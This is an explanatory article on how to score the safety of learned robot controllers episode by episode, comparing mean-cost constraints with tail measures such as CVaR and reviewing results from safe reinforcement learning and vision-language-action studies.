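# Per-episode safety distributions and tail risk in evaluating learned controllers

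## Episodes, safety costs and how a run is scored

A learned controller is a program that operates a machine, such as a robot arm, a walking robot, a car, or a simulation of one of these, using behaviour it learned in training instead of rules written by an engineer. Its core is a policy, the learned rule that maps observations (camera images, joint angles, distances to obstacles) to actions such as motor commands. To find out whether the controller is safe, engineers run it many times, add up the unsafe moments in each run, and usually compare the average over all runs with a limit. That average can stay under the limit while a small share of runs goes far over it, and those few runs may be the ones that hurt somebody or break something. Researchers who study per-episode safety distributions keep the score of every run and look at how the scores are spread, especially at the bad end, called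 the tail.

Which runs make up the tail depends on how one scores a run, and the scores in common use disagree.

### The constrained problem

An episode is one complete run of the controller on a task, from reset to success, failure or time limit. At each step $t$ the policy receives the state $s_t$ and outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ for progress on the task and a cost $c_t \ge 0$ for unsafe behaviour. The standard frame for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which goes back to the mathematician Eitan Altman. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the two functions that assign reward and cost, a distribution of starting states, a time limit, and a budget $d$. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write the totals for an episode $\tau$ of $T$ steps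 as

$$R(\tau)=r_0+r_1+\dots+r_{T-1}, \qquad C(\tau)=c_0+c_1+\dots+c_{T-1}.$$

$C(\tau)$ is the episodic cost, and the budget is the largest episodic cost that the evaluator regards as acceptable. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le d .$$

Tetteh and Fleming use Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In its speed-limited walking and running tasks, a step costs 1 if the robot moves too fast and 0 otherwise. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so a robot that runs for all 1,000 steps may break the speed limit on 2.5% of them, on average. Another task, discussed below, allows a cost of 5 in 50 steps, or 10%. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without the episode length and step cost.

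Training algorithms usually discount future costs, multiplying a cost $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a collision 500 steps ahead carries about 0.7% of the weight of an immediate one. Tetteh and Fleming drop this discount when they evaluate a finished policy. Unless stated otherwise, episodic cost means the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode.

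The constraint applies to an average, so it can require little of a single episode. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, separate budget tasks, where some cost is tolerable, from binary tasks, where one violation makes the whole episode unsafe. A walking robot that must never fall has a binary task with a budget of zero. Since costs cannot be negative, an average of zero means that practically every episode has zero cost. With any positive budget, low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes an alternative that limits the expected cost at every step, $\mathbb{E}[c_t \mid s_t] \le \epsilon$ for all $t$, and recommends it for avoiding accidents, while the limit on the whole episode suits totals such as energy use. The stepwise limit is stricter about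 when costs occur, but it still limits only an expected value.

### Why one episode differs from the next

Running the same policy twice will usually give two different costs. The starting state may differ, for instance in the angle of the arm or the position of the cup, and so may the scene, meaning the furniture, hazards and lighting. Sensors add noise to what the policy receives. The physics can also include randomness. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the next state as $x_{t+1} = f^*(x_t, a_t) + w_t$, where $w_t$ is a random disturbance, and takes the expected cost over both the starting state and the disturbances. Many policies also output a probability distribution over actions and sample from it, so they can behave differently even in identical situations.

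An evaluator can remove some of these sources of randomness. Tetteh and Fleming execute the mean action instead of a sampled one and reset each test episode from a fixed, numbered random seed. In their navigation tasks, every reset draws a new layout, which presumably causes most of the spread in cost. If the same policy sampled its actions in use, its cost distribution would be different and might have a longer tail.

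The sources of variation also differ in importance. In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into motor commands. They varied the scene, the wording of the instruction and the camera image separately across ten simulated scenarios. Changes to the scene or the image made behaviour much less safe, but rewording the instruction had little effect unless it became ambiguous or hostile. A test that only rewords the instruction would therefore miss most of the tail that scene changes produce.

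### Scoring a single episode

Suppose a robot arm wipes a table in episodes of 16 steps, and the contact force should not exceed 50 newtons (N). In one invented episode, called "the scrape", the force sensor records 0, 10, 30, 52, 54, 57, 59, 56, 40, 20, 51, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 N.

The simplest score is whether the arm exceeded the 50 N limit at any step, and it did. If each step above 50 N costs 1, the summed cost is 6. The depth of the worst violation is 9 N, from the step at 59 N. The longest streak of unsafe steps is 5, because the step at 51 N is separate from the other five.

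In another invented episode, "the knock", the force stays below 20 N except for a single step at 120 N. In one more, "the chatter", it alternates between 45 and 53 N throughout.

| Episode | Limit broken? | Summed cost | Worst violation | Longest unsafe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape | yes | 6 | 9 N | 5 steps |
| Knock | yes | 1 | 70 N | 1 step |
| Chatter | yes | 8 | 3 N | 1 step |

If these three episodes came from a test of ten and the other seven never exceeded 50 N, the worst 10% would be one of these three, and which one would depend only on the scoring rule. It would be the chatter by summed cost, the knock by depth, and the scrape by longest run. The yes-or-no score would leave all three tied.

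Even the summed cost depends on how each step is scored. If a step's cost is the number of newtons above the limit instead of a flat 1, the totals become 29 for the scrape, 70 for the knock and 24 for the chatter, which moves the chatter from the worst of the three to the mildest.

No single score suits every hazard. Whether a glass breaks depends on the peak force, so depth is a suitable score. A burn depends on how long the contact lasts, which favors a sum or a run length. For a fall from a ledge, it may be enough to record whether the fall happened.

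Published evaluations use versions of all four scores. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses the yes-or-no score. An episode counts as violating if it ever incurs a positive constraint penalty, and the violation rate is the share of such episodes, out of 100 by default. The rate is easy to read and compare, but it ignores severity. With a 200 N ceiling, a 201 N contact and a 500 N impact count the same. For this reason, *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores the depth of the worst violation.

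Lyu and colleagues start from a signed margin, for example the allowable force minus the measured force, or the distance to a hot object minus the smallest safe distance. A negative margin is a violation. They add a warning band just above zero, where cost already accrues and grows as the margin shrinks. They also count exposure time, the number of steps spent in the warning band or in violation. With a warning band of 10 N in the table-wiping example, the chatter spends all 16 steps exposed, the scrape 6 and the knock 1. Exposure time therefore captures sustained operation close to the limit, which a violation count can miss entirely. In one episode that Lyu and colleagues analyse, a robot lifts a pot successfully and crosses a spatial boundary only briefly, yet it spends about 62% of the episode inside at least one warning or violation zone. They chose this episode as an illustration, so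 it does not show how common such behaviour is.

The longest unsafe run is the basis of a measure from Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. Their motivating example has two paths around a forbidden zone with similar summed costs. On one path the longest stay inside the zone is 8 steps, on the other it is 3, and they argue that one long stay does more harm than a few short ones. Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode $\tau$ in a batch $D$ one finds the longest unbroken run of costly steps, $d_\tau^{\max}$, and divides it by the episode's length $l_\tau$. One keeps the largest ratio in the batch and averages over batches:

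$$\mathrm{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}, \qquad \mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{MCC}_D\right].$$

The scrape has a ratio of 5/16, about 0.31, and the knock and the chatter have 1/16 each. A batch of these three would score 0.31, the highest of the three ratios. A variant of EMCC averages the scores of only the worst share of batches.

EMCC is a measure for training, when the policy changes from batch to batch. Because it takes the maximum over a batch, its value depends on batch size, and some of the algorithms in the study collect 10 or 20 episodes per batch while others collect one. If one episode in ten contains a long unsafe run, a batch of one will include such a run 10% of the time and a batch of ten will include one 65% of the time, even if the policy behaves the same way. For a finished policy, it seems better to skip the batches, record the longest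 unsafe run (or its ratio to the episode length) for each episode, and treat that number like any other score.

### When the episode ends early

Summed cost also favours episodes that end early, because they have less time to accumulate cost. Suppose a task has a limit of 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. One robot drags along a wall for 60 consecutive steps, frees itself and continues to the end. Its episodic cost is 60, far over budget. Another robot touches the wall for 3 steps and tips over at step 40, so the simulator ends the episode. Its cost is 3, which is well within budget and one-twentieth of the first robot's, even though it crashed.

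Dividing cost by episode length reverses the order of the crash and the drag, since 3/40 is 0.075 and 60/1,000 is 0.06. This is one reason why Eckel and colleagues normalise their run lengths. In one of their tasks, a simulated one-legged robot hops under a speed limit, and this is the only task in their set that allows early termination. In the first third of training, the algorithm TRPO-Lag had lower episodic costs than SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter. On EMCC (the worst 10% of batches) the order flipped, with 0.85 for TRPO-Lag against 0.76 for SAC-LB. This is weak evidence, because the figures average only three training runs and TRPO-Lag is one of the algorithms with ten episodes per batch, which by itself raises its EMCC.

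Normalising cost by episode length can also distort the score. An episode that ends after two steps, one of them unsafe, gets a ratio of 0.5, the same as an episode with 500 unsafe steps out of 1,000. A robot that causes damage and then stands still until time runs out lowers its ratio with every safe step. It is clearer to report each episode's length and the reason it ended alongside the cost, or to assign a large cost to the crash itself.

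Sun and colleagues end a training episode as soon as its accumulated cost exceeds the limit. They prove, for a deterministic version of the problem, that the best policy stays the same provided that the reward for being stopped is low enough. Stopping early can make learning faster, but in an evaluation it hides how much higher the cost would have gone. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, explain in a footnote that some algorithms in their results have costs of exactly 25.00 because the rule halts the episode there. If every test episode stops at the limit, no average over bad episodes can go much beyond it, however unsafe the policy is.

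### From scores to a distribution

Once every episode has a score, the scores form a distribution. Let $C$ be the score of a randomly drawn episode, with larger values worse. The distribution function

$$F(x) = P(C \le x)$$

gives the share of episodes with a score of at most $x$. The exceedance rate at a threshold $x$ is the remainder, $P(C > x) = 1 - F(x)$. The quantile runs in the other direction. For a share $u$ it is the smallest score that at least that share of episodes does not exceed:

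$$F^{-1}(u) = \inf\{x : F(x) \ge u\}.$$

The 0.9 quantile marks the point where the worst tenth of episodes begins. In finance this point has the name value-at-risk.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score within the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming define it by averaging the quantiles in the tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

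*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a review of the subject from control theory, gives an equivalent form that is easier to use by hand. With $q = F^{-1}(1-\alpha)$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = q + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C - q,\, 0)\right].$$

The same quantity also goes by expected shortfall, average value-at-risk and expected tail loss.

Tetteh and Fleming illustrate these measures with 100 episodes, of which 90 have a cost of zero and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, and the exceedance rate at a budget of 25 is 10%. The 0.9 quantile is 0, because exactly 90% of the episodes cost nothing. CVaR at 0.1 is therefore $0 + 10/0.1 = 100$, four times the budget, while the mean is well below it. They call a policy tail-safe when its CVaR at 0.1 is no larger than the budget, so this policy is not tail-safe. If the ten bad episodes had cost 30 each, the exceedance rate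 would still be 10%, because it measures only how often episodes exceed the budget, but CVaR, which measures how costly the worst episodes are, would drop to 30.

Eckel and colleagues, like many others, define CVaR as the mean of all scores at or above the quantile, a shortcut that gives the wrong answer in this example. The quantile is 0 and every episode scores at or above it, so the shortcut returns 10, the ordinary mean. Replacing "at or above" with "above" gives the correct 100 here, but it fails in other cases. If only five episodes had a cost of 100, the worst ten would be five at 100 and five at 0, so CVaR at 0.1 would be 50, but the amended shortcut would still return 100.

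The problem is the jump in the distribution at zero. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) corrects the definition by counting only the part of the probability at the quantile that is required to bring the tail to its specified probability. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, had already pointed out that most definitions agree for continuous losses but can differ when there are jumps. Jumps are the normal case for episodic costs, which are often whole numbers with many zeros, though they may be a technicality for investment returns. The two formulas above handle jumps correctly.

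Papers also differ in how they state the CVaR level. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses $\alpha$ for the share of worst cases, as above. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), whose work on investment portfolios made CVaR popular, use the probability of staying below the quantile, so their 0.9 is the 0.1 used here. In a test of 100 episodes, CVaR at 0.1 is the mean of the ten highest costs, a sample small enough that the estimate has a large error. The same calculation works for the depth of the worst violation or the length of the longest unsafe stretch. Applying it to a safety margin requires flipping the sign first, because lower margins are worse.

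### Success, failure and shields

A robot that never moves has a safety cost of zero in every episode, even in the tail of the distribution, so safety scores should be reported with task results. Lyu and colleagues classify each episode by whether the policy completed the task and whether any hard violation occurred, which gives four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. They report the rate of each outcome for four of the policies they ran in simulation. Among these, OpenVLA-oft, a VLA, did best, and ACT, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, did worst.

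| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

ACT succeeded less often than OpenVLA-oft (32% against 48%), but it was not safer. Of ACT's failures, 54% were unsafe, against 29% for OpenVLA-oft, and more than a third of ACT's successes also involved a violation. The success rates alone would not have shown either fact. The four outcomes still share the weakness of any yes-or-no score. If the arm finished wiping the table, the scrape, the knock and the chatter all count as unsafe successes, and telling them apart requires the distribution of a graded score.

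The controller under test may also contain a shield, a runtime component that checks each action the policy proposes and blocks, corrects or replaces any it classifies as unsafe. The episodic cost then measures the policy and shield together, because it depends on the actions the machine carried out.

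## Why a safe average can hide unsafe episodes

In the earlier example of 90 episodes at no cost and 10 at a cost of 100, the mean is 10 and the CVaR at 0.1 is 100, against a budget of 25. This is the largest possible gap for that mean. Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth of episodes can contain at most all of the cost, which makes its average at most ten times the overall mean. A policy with a mean of exactly 25 can therefore have a CVaR at 0.1 anywhere between 25 and 250. We can conclude from the mean alone that a policy is tail-safe only if the mean is 2.5 or lower.

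A policy can also stay within its cost budget on average while exceeding it in most episodes. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two steps, where moving costs 1, standing still costs nothing and the budget is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8. But in 81% of episodes it moves twice, and the cost is then 2, which is 0.05 over the budget.

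### Two policies with the same mean

Many training algorithms for the constrained problem use a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that works as a price on cost. Training pushes the policy towards a high value of

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

where $J_R$ is the mean return (total reward) of an episode and $J_C$ is its mean cost. After each batch of episodes the algorithm adjusts the price with a small step size $\eta$:

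$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr).$$

A steadier policy that costs 10 in every episode has the same $J_C - d$ as the policy above, $-15$, so the Lagrange multiplier falls by $15\eta$ for both. The algorithm therefore reduces the penalty on cost even for the policy that puts one episode in ten at four times the budget. The objective also gives equal weight to reductions in high-cost and low-cost episodes. Over 100 episodes, lowering the cost of ten from 100 to 90 reduces the mean by 1, and so does lowering the cost of all 100 from 10 to 9.

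In practice the algorithm estimates $J_C$ from a batch, so the spread across episodes affects individual updates. With batches of ten, the uneven policy produces three or more bad episodes about 7% of the time, which puts the batch mean at 30 or higher and raises the Lagrange multiplier. About 35% of its batches contain no bad episodes, which lowers the multiplier by $25\eta$. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, the average change per update is still $-15\eta$.

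The effect can be large in a real training run. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to cross a flat map with a hazardous area, under a cost budget of 15. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no safety constraint, had a mean cost of 21.7 and a CVaR at 0.1 of 56.5. SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier on cost, lowered the mean to 14.3, within budget, but raised the CVaR to 141.8. Nearly all of its cost came from the worst 30 of 300 test episodes. The 300 episodes pool three training seeds, however, so one bad training run may account for most of the tail.

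### Where the bad episodes come from

Some bad episodes are hazardous from the start. In the navigation tasks of Tetteh and Fleming, for instance, the random layout may put a hazard between the robot and its goal. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the household situations that most often cause problems for a simulated VLA-driven robot. They include tight corners, dense groups of fragile objects, dangerous equipment, and things that a bump can topple, such as a knife balanced on the edge of a table. Another is blind spots, where the robot hits an object that it saw a few steps earlier but can no longer see.

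When each step in violation costs about 1, an episode's cost reaches the hundreds only if the robot stays in violation for hundreds of steps, so a difficult start alone is not enough. Tetteh and Fleming plotted the running total of cost over 40 episodes for one policy per task, and the worst navigation episodes kept accumulating violations over large parts of the run. Yang and colleagues saw robots early in training step into a hazard and fail to get out. In an accident log from Zhang and colleagues, a robot drives into the same door on consecutive steps.

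Compounding errors make such episodes more likely. A policy learns to act in the situations it meets during training. A small mistake takes it somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where its next action is a little worse, and so on until it reaches a situation for which it has learned nothing useful. How unsafe the episode becomes then depends on how quickly the robot recovers. Suppose one episode in ten goes wrong early on, and the robot then has a 1% chance per step of getting free. The unsafe stretch lasts 100 steps on average, so the mean over all episodes is again 10 unsafe steps. At a 5% chance per step, the average stretch shrinks to 20 steps, although just as many episodes go wrong.

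Researchers often call such cost distributions heavy-tailed, as Yang and colleagues do in passing. In the loose sense, this means that a few episodes are much worse than the rest. In the strict sense, a tail is heavy if $P(C > x)$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{sx}P(C > x)$ grows without limit for every $s > 0$. Cost summed over a fixed horizon cannot meet the strict definition if the cost per step is bounded. If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, an episode of at most $H$ steps never costs more than $H c_{\max}$, so $P(C > x)$ is zero beyond that point. Even without a time limit, the trapped robot's total cost would not be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because its chance of still being stuck after $x$ steps shrinks exponentially, as $0.99^x$.

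If the cost distribution is strictly heavy-tailed, its mean can be infinite, and one of the next thousand episodes may have a far higher cost than any before it. A bounded cost has a known maximum and a finite CVaR, but that maximum can still be far above the budget. For example, an episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of up to 1 per step can reach a total of 1,000, which is 40 times a budget of 25.

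### Five algorithms on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the tail is for five algorithms that constrain the mean. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each add a multiplier to a common reinforcement learning method, while CPO and FOCOPS build the constraint into each policy update. A simulated point robot had to reach goals (PointGoal1 and the harder PointGoal2) or press the right button (PointButton1) among hazards. They ran the final policy of each training run for 100 episodes, computed the statistics for each run and averaged them over runs. The budget was 25.

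| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
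| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The tails range from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, and no row is tail-safe. Eight of the nine rows also fail the ordinary test because their mean cost is above 25. An evaluator who looked only at the mean would still have rejected those eight policies, missing only how bad their worst episodes were. SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 is unsafe in nearly all episodes. Its worst ten account for about a quarter of the total cost, and the other ninety still average around 40.

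CPO on PointGoal1 is the only row in which a safe average hides an unsafe tail. Its mean cost is 19, but its CVaR at 0.1 is 139. The worst ten episodes contain almost three quarters of the total cost, and the other ninety average less than 6. CPO also mostly fails at the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms, so its low mean cost is not a result of good driving.

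PointPush1, another task, in which the robot pushes a box, gives clearer examples. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR at 0.1 of 76, while OQ-SAC had a mean of 20 and a CVaR at 0.1 of 204. Tetteh and Fleming report OQ-SAC's ratio of CVaR to mean as 10.2, which must reflect rounding of the mean, since the ratio cannot exceed 10. Practically all of OQ-SAC's cost fell in its worst tenth of episodes. Its return was also close to zero.

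### Tightening the constraint

A natural response is to constrain the policy more strictly or to constrain the tail itself. Tetteh and Fleming report on an archive of 38 training runs with four kinds of stronger constraint, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1.

Thirteen runs used feasibility gating, in which a critic, a network that predicts the consequences of an action, estimates whether a violation will occur. In one version, the policy pursues reward where the critic predicts safety and tries only to escape danger elsewhere. Four other runs gave the policy the unused share of its budget as an extra input and replaced the reward with a penalty once the budget was gone. Twelve runs kept the ordinary critic for mean cost but set the multiplier from the tail of the ten most recent training episodes. The remaining nine used a critic that predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each action,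 so that the policy is penalized for the high-cost end of the predicted distribution.

All four kinds failed in the same way. On PointGoal1, as the penalty on cost grew, the return approached zero while CVaR at 0.1 stayed above roughly 130 and often rose. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings with $\lambda$ close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over budget. On PointButton1, the return was near zero at every setting and CVaR at 0.1 was between 200 and 420. The 38 runs are limited evidence because each is a single configuration with one training seed, and the comparison of finished policies on PointGoal1 covers only 17 points, including an unconstrained reference.

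Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may occupy places the robot has to pass through, which would make it hard to penalise danger without penalising the task. That could explain why the trained policies' return falls, but not why their tail stays so high once return is about zero. A robot that never left its starting position on PointGoal1 would also have a return of about zero, but it would presumably spend almost no time in hazards and would therefore be tail-safe. So at least part of the failure seems to lie in the training, which did not find even this trivial solution, and the results do not prove that the task rules out a safe and useful policy.

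### Success on locomotion

The results differ for simulated walking, hopping and running robots under a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming compared OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC) with SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on four of these locomotion tasks and four navigation tasks. OQ-SAC penalises the average of the worst quarter of predicted cost quantiles. During training, it also nudges each action in a direction that could bring more reward and less cost, so that caution does not stop it from exploring. They ran each policy for 100 test episodes and counted a method as safe only if the policy from every training seed was tail-safe.

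On HalfCheetah, a running task, OQ-SAC had a return of 2,868 and a CVaR at 0.1 of zero. SAC-Lagrangian had a higher mean return, 3,255, but its results varied enormously between seeds and its CVaR at 0.1 was 597. OQ-SAC was also safe on Hopper and Ant. On Walker2d, four of its five seeds were safe and the fifth just missed, at 28.3. No method was tail-safe on the four navigation tasks, where CVaR at 0.1 ranged from 76 to 475 and no mean return exceeded 8.

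OQ-SAC's penalty on the tail does not explain its success. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on mean cost, the policies for HalfCheetah and Hopper were still tail-safe on every seed, and the return on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246. Plain SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on both tasks when they trained it against a budget of 10 or 5 and tested it against 25, though they tried only one seed. This lowered the return on HalfCheetah to 1,693.

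Their explanation is that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. Of 200 episodes from one OQ-SAC policy, 100% were within budget on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, with median returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in return.

This account is partly true by definition, because every tail-safe policy has frequent safe episodes. If the ten worst of 100 episodes average at most 25, the mildest of those ten also scores at most 25, so at least 91 of the 100 episodes are within budget. It is unclear why training finds tail-safe policies for locomotion but not for navigation. One plausible reason is that a running robot can slow down anywhere, whereas the way around a hazard depends on the layout.

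Tetteh and Fleming tried to get at this by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and leaving everything else alone.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With one, four and eight hazards, the return barely changes while the tail grows, which fits the idea that crowded layouts make the tail harder to control. The run with two hazards breaks this pattern with a return below zero. Its training probably went wrong, since the robot did well with both fewer and more hazards. The run is still a useful example, because 94 of its 100 episodes were within budget and the other six must have averaged between about 177 and 194. At the bottom of the table, going from eight hazards to sixteen lowers the exceedance rate but more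 than doubles the CVaR.

The test used only one training seed per setting, and no setting was tail-safe, so it never shows a task changing from controllable to uncontrollable. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge this and a larger problem. At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, but none did on any navigation task, so their data cannot separate the effect of hazard layout from other differences between the two groups. Most results use three training seeds, and each CVaR is calculated from only ten episodes. OQ-SAC used a fixed multiplier chosen separately for each task. The robots had a single cost signal and used compact sensor readings, so camera-based policies remain untested.

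### A camera-based policy with a short tail

Zhang and colleagues did use cameras, and their result looks much better. They started from SPOC, a VLA trained by imitation to find and fetch objects in simulated homes, and continued its training with a Lagrange multiplier on expected cost. They set the cost limit at 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a version of SPOC that its developers had tuned by reinforcement learning for task success alone. They trained the model in scenes designed to include the corners, fragile objects and other hazards listed above. Its mean cost was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's on average over three tasks, and its success rate was 3.85% higher.

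They then plotted the cost of every test episode. No episode of the safety-trained policy had a cost above 10, and its highest cost was one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. The plot probably doesn't cover all three tasks. On the hardest one, which combines finding an object with picking it up, their robustness table gives the policy a mean cost of 8.98. If no episode exceeded 10, nearly every episode would need a cost just under 10 to produce that mean. The correlations they report between cost and success also imply a sample of about 190 episodes, roughly the size of the test set for one task. The distribution may well describe only the object-finding task, where the mean was 1.85.

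Zhang and colleagues constrained only the mean cost, but the tail shrank too. This is consistent with the arithmetic at the start of the section, because with a mean of 1.85 the CVaR at 0.1 cannot exceed 18.5. Lowering the mean far enough does limit the tail, if the task allows it. The choice of training scenes also mattered a great deal. When they trained with the same constraint in simple one-room scenes without the planted hazards, the mean cost was 5.01 instead of 1.85 and the success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

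Zhang and colleagues also tested the policies in scenes with novel goals and unfamiliar instructions, where almost every episode fails. FLaRe's average cost there was 71.68, SPOC's was 14.63 and the safety-trained policy's was 2.20. FLaRe kept colliding with things, while the safety-trained policy explored cautiously for a while and then often stopped moving. Stopping is sensible for a robot that can't find a bed, but less so for one that must not stop where it is. Zhang and colleagues claim that safety has become largely independent of task success, because the correlation between cost and success weakened from −0.39 to −0.18 and was no longer significant at the 1% level. Its p-value was 0.014, so some correlation probably remains.

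Other work on VLAs gives less reason to trust averages. Fan and colleagues found that fifteen tabletop policies with mean success above 90% were still unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalizing expected cost often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its alternative resembles feasibility gating and uses a critic to separate pursuing reward from recovering near danger. The paper reports 57% less cumulative cost than the method of Zhang and colleagues, but that figure is a mean, so it doesn't show how the tail changed.

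### Training on the tail

If the mean gives the wrong signal, one can train on a different one. Yang and colleagues designed WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic) to do this. Where SAC-Lagrangian predicts only the expected future cost $Q$ of an action, WCSAC also predicts its variance $V$. It treats future cost as normally distributed, which gives a closed formula for the CVaR of the worst share $\alpha$:

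$$\Gamma_\alpha = Q + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\alpha = 0.1$ the factor in front of the square root is about 1.75. The multiplier then responds to $\Gamma_\alpha - d$ instead of $Q - d$.

This formula separates the two policies with a mean of 10 when it is applied to whole episodes. The steady policy has no variance, so $\Gamma$ is 10 and the penalty weight on cost falls. The uneven policy has a standard deviation of 30, so $\Gamma$ is about 63 and the weight rises. That still underestimates the uneven policy's true CVaR at 0.1, which is 100, because costs of 0 and 100 are far from normally distributed. The formula can also overestimate. If one episode in a hundred costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, it gives about 185, while the true value is 100.

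On the map with the budget of 15, the tail came down as the algorithm focused on a smaller share of bad outcomes:

| Algorithm | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Only the last version is tail-safe. Its loss of return is modest, given that random actions score −20.1, and the robot still reached the goal while keeping well away from the hazard. Training on the tail therefore worked on this navigation task, but the goal and the hazard stayed in the same place in every episode and only the robot's start varied, so the policy could learn one safe route. Yang and colleagues also trained on a map that changed with each episode, but they report average costs and no CVaR for that map.

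Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to WCSAC's bell curve because it misjudges how fast the tail falls off. Their algorithm, EVO, collects the episodes that cost more than the mean and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excess, a choice that comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values. Under this distribution the chance that the excess is at most $z$ is

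$$1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. EVO reads a high quantile off the fitted curve, adds it to the mean and requires the sum to stay within budget. Suppose the mean is 10, twenty episodes in a hundred lie above it, and the fit gives $\sigma = 40$ and $\xi = -0.2$. (A negative $\xi$ means that the cost has a ceiling.) Three quarters of those twenty episodes then exceed the mean by less than 48. The constrained quantity is 58, far over a budget of 25, and training has to bring it down.

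Because extreme episodes are scarce, EVO also replays them more often during training and reuses reweighted data from earlier policies. Gao and colleagues prove bounds on constraint violations during policy updates, and they report significantly fewer violations in training than the methods they compared it with, at competitive returns. However, fewer violations do not necessarily mean a lower CVaR, because a limit on a quantile restricts how often episodes exceed it but does not directly restrict by how much. In the example, 5% of episodes would still have costs above 58, and those costs could be anything up to the ceiling.

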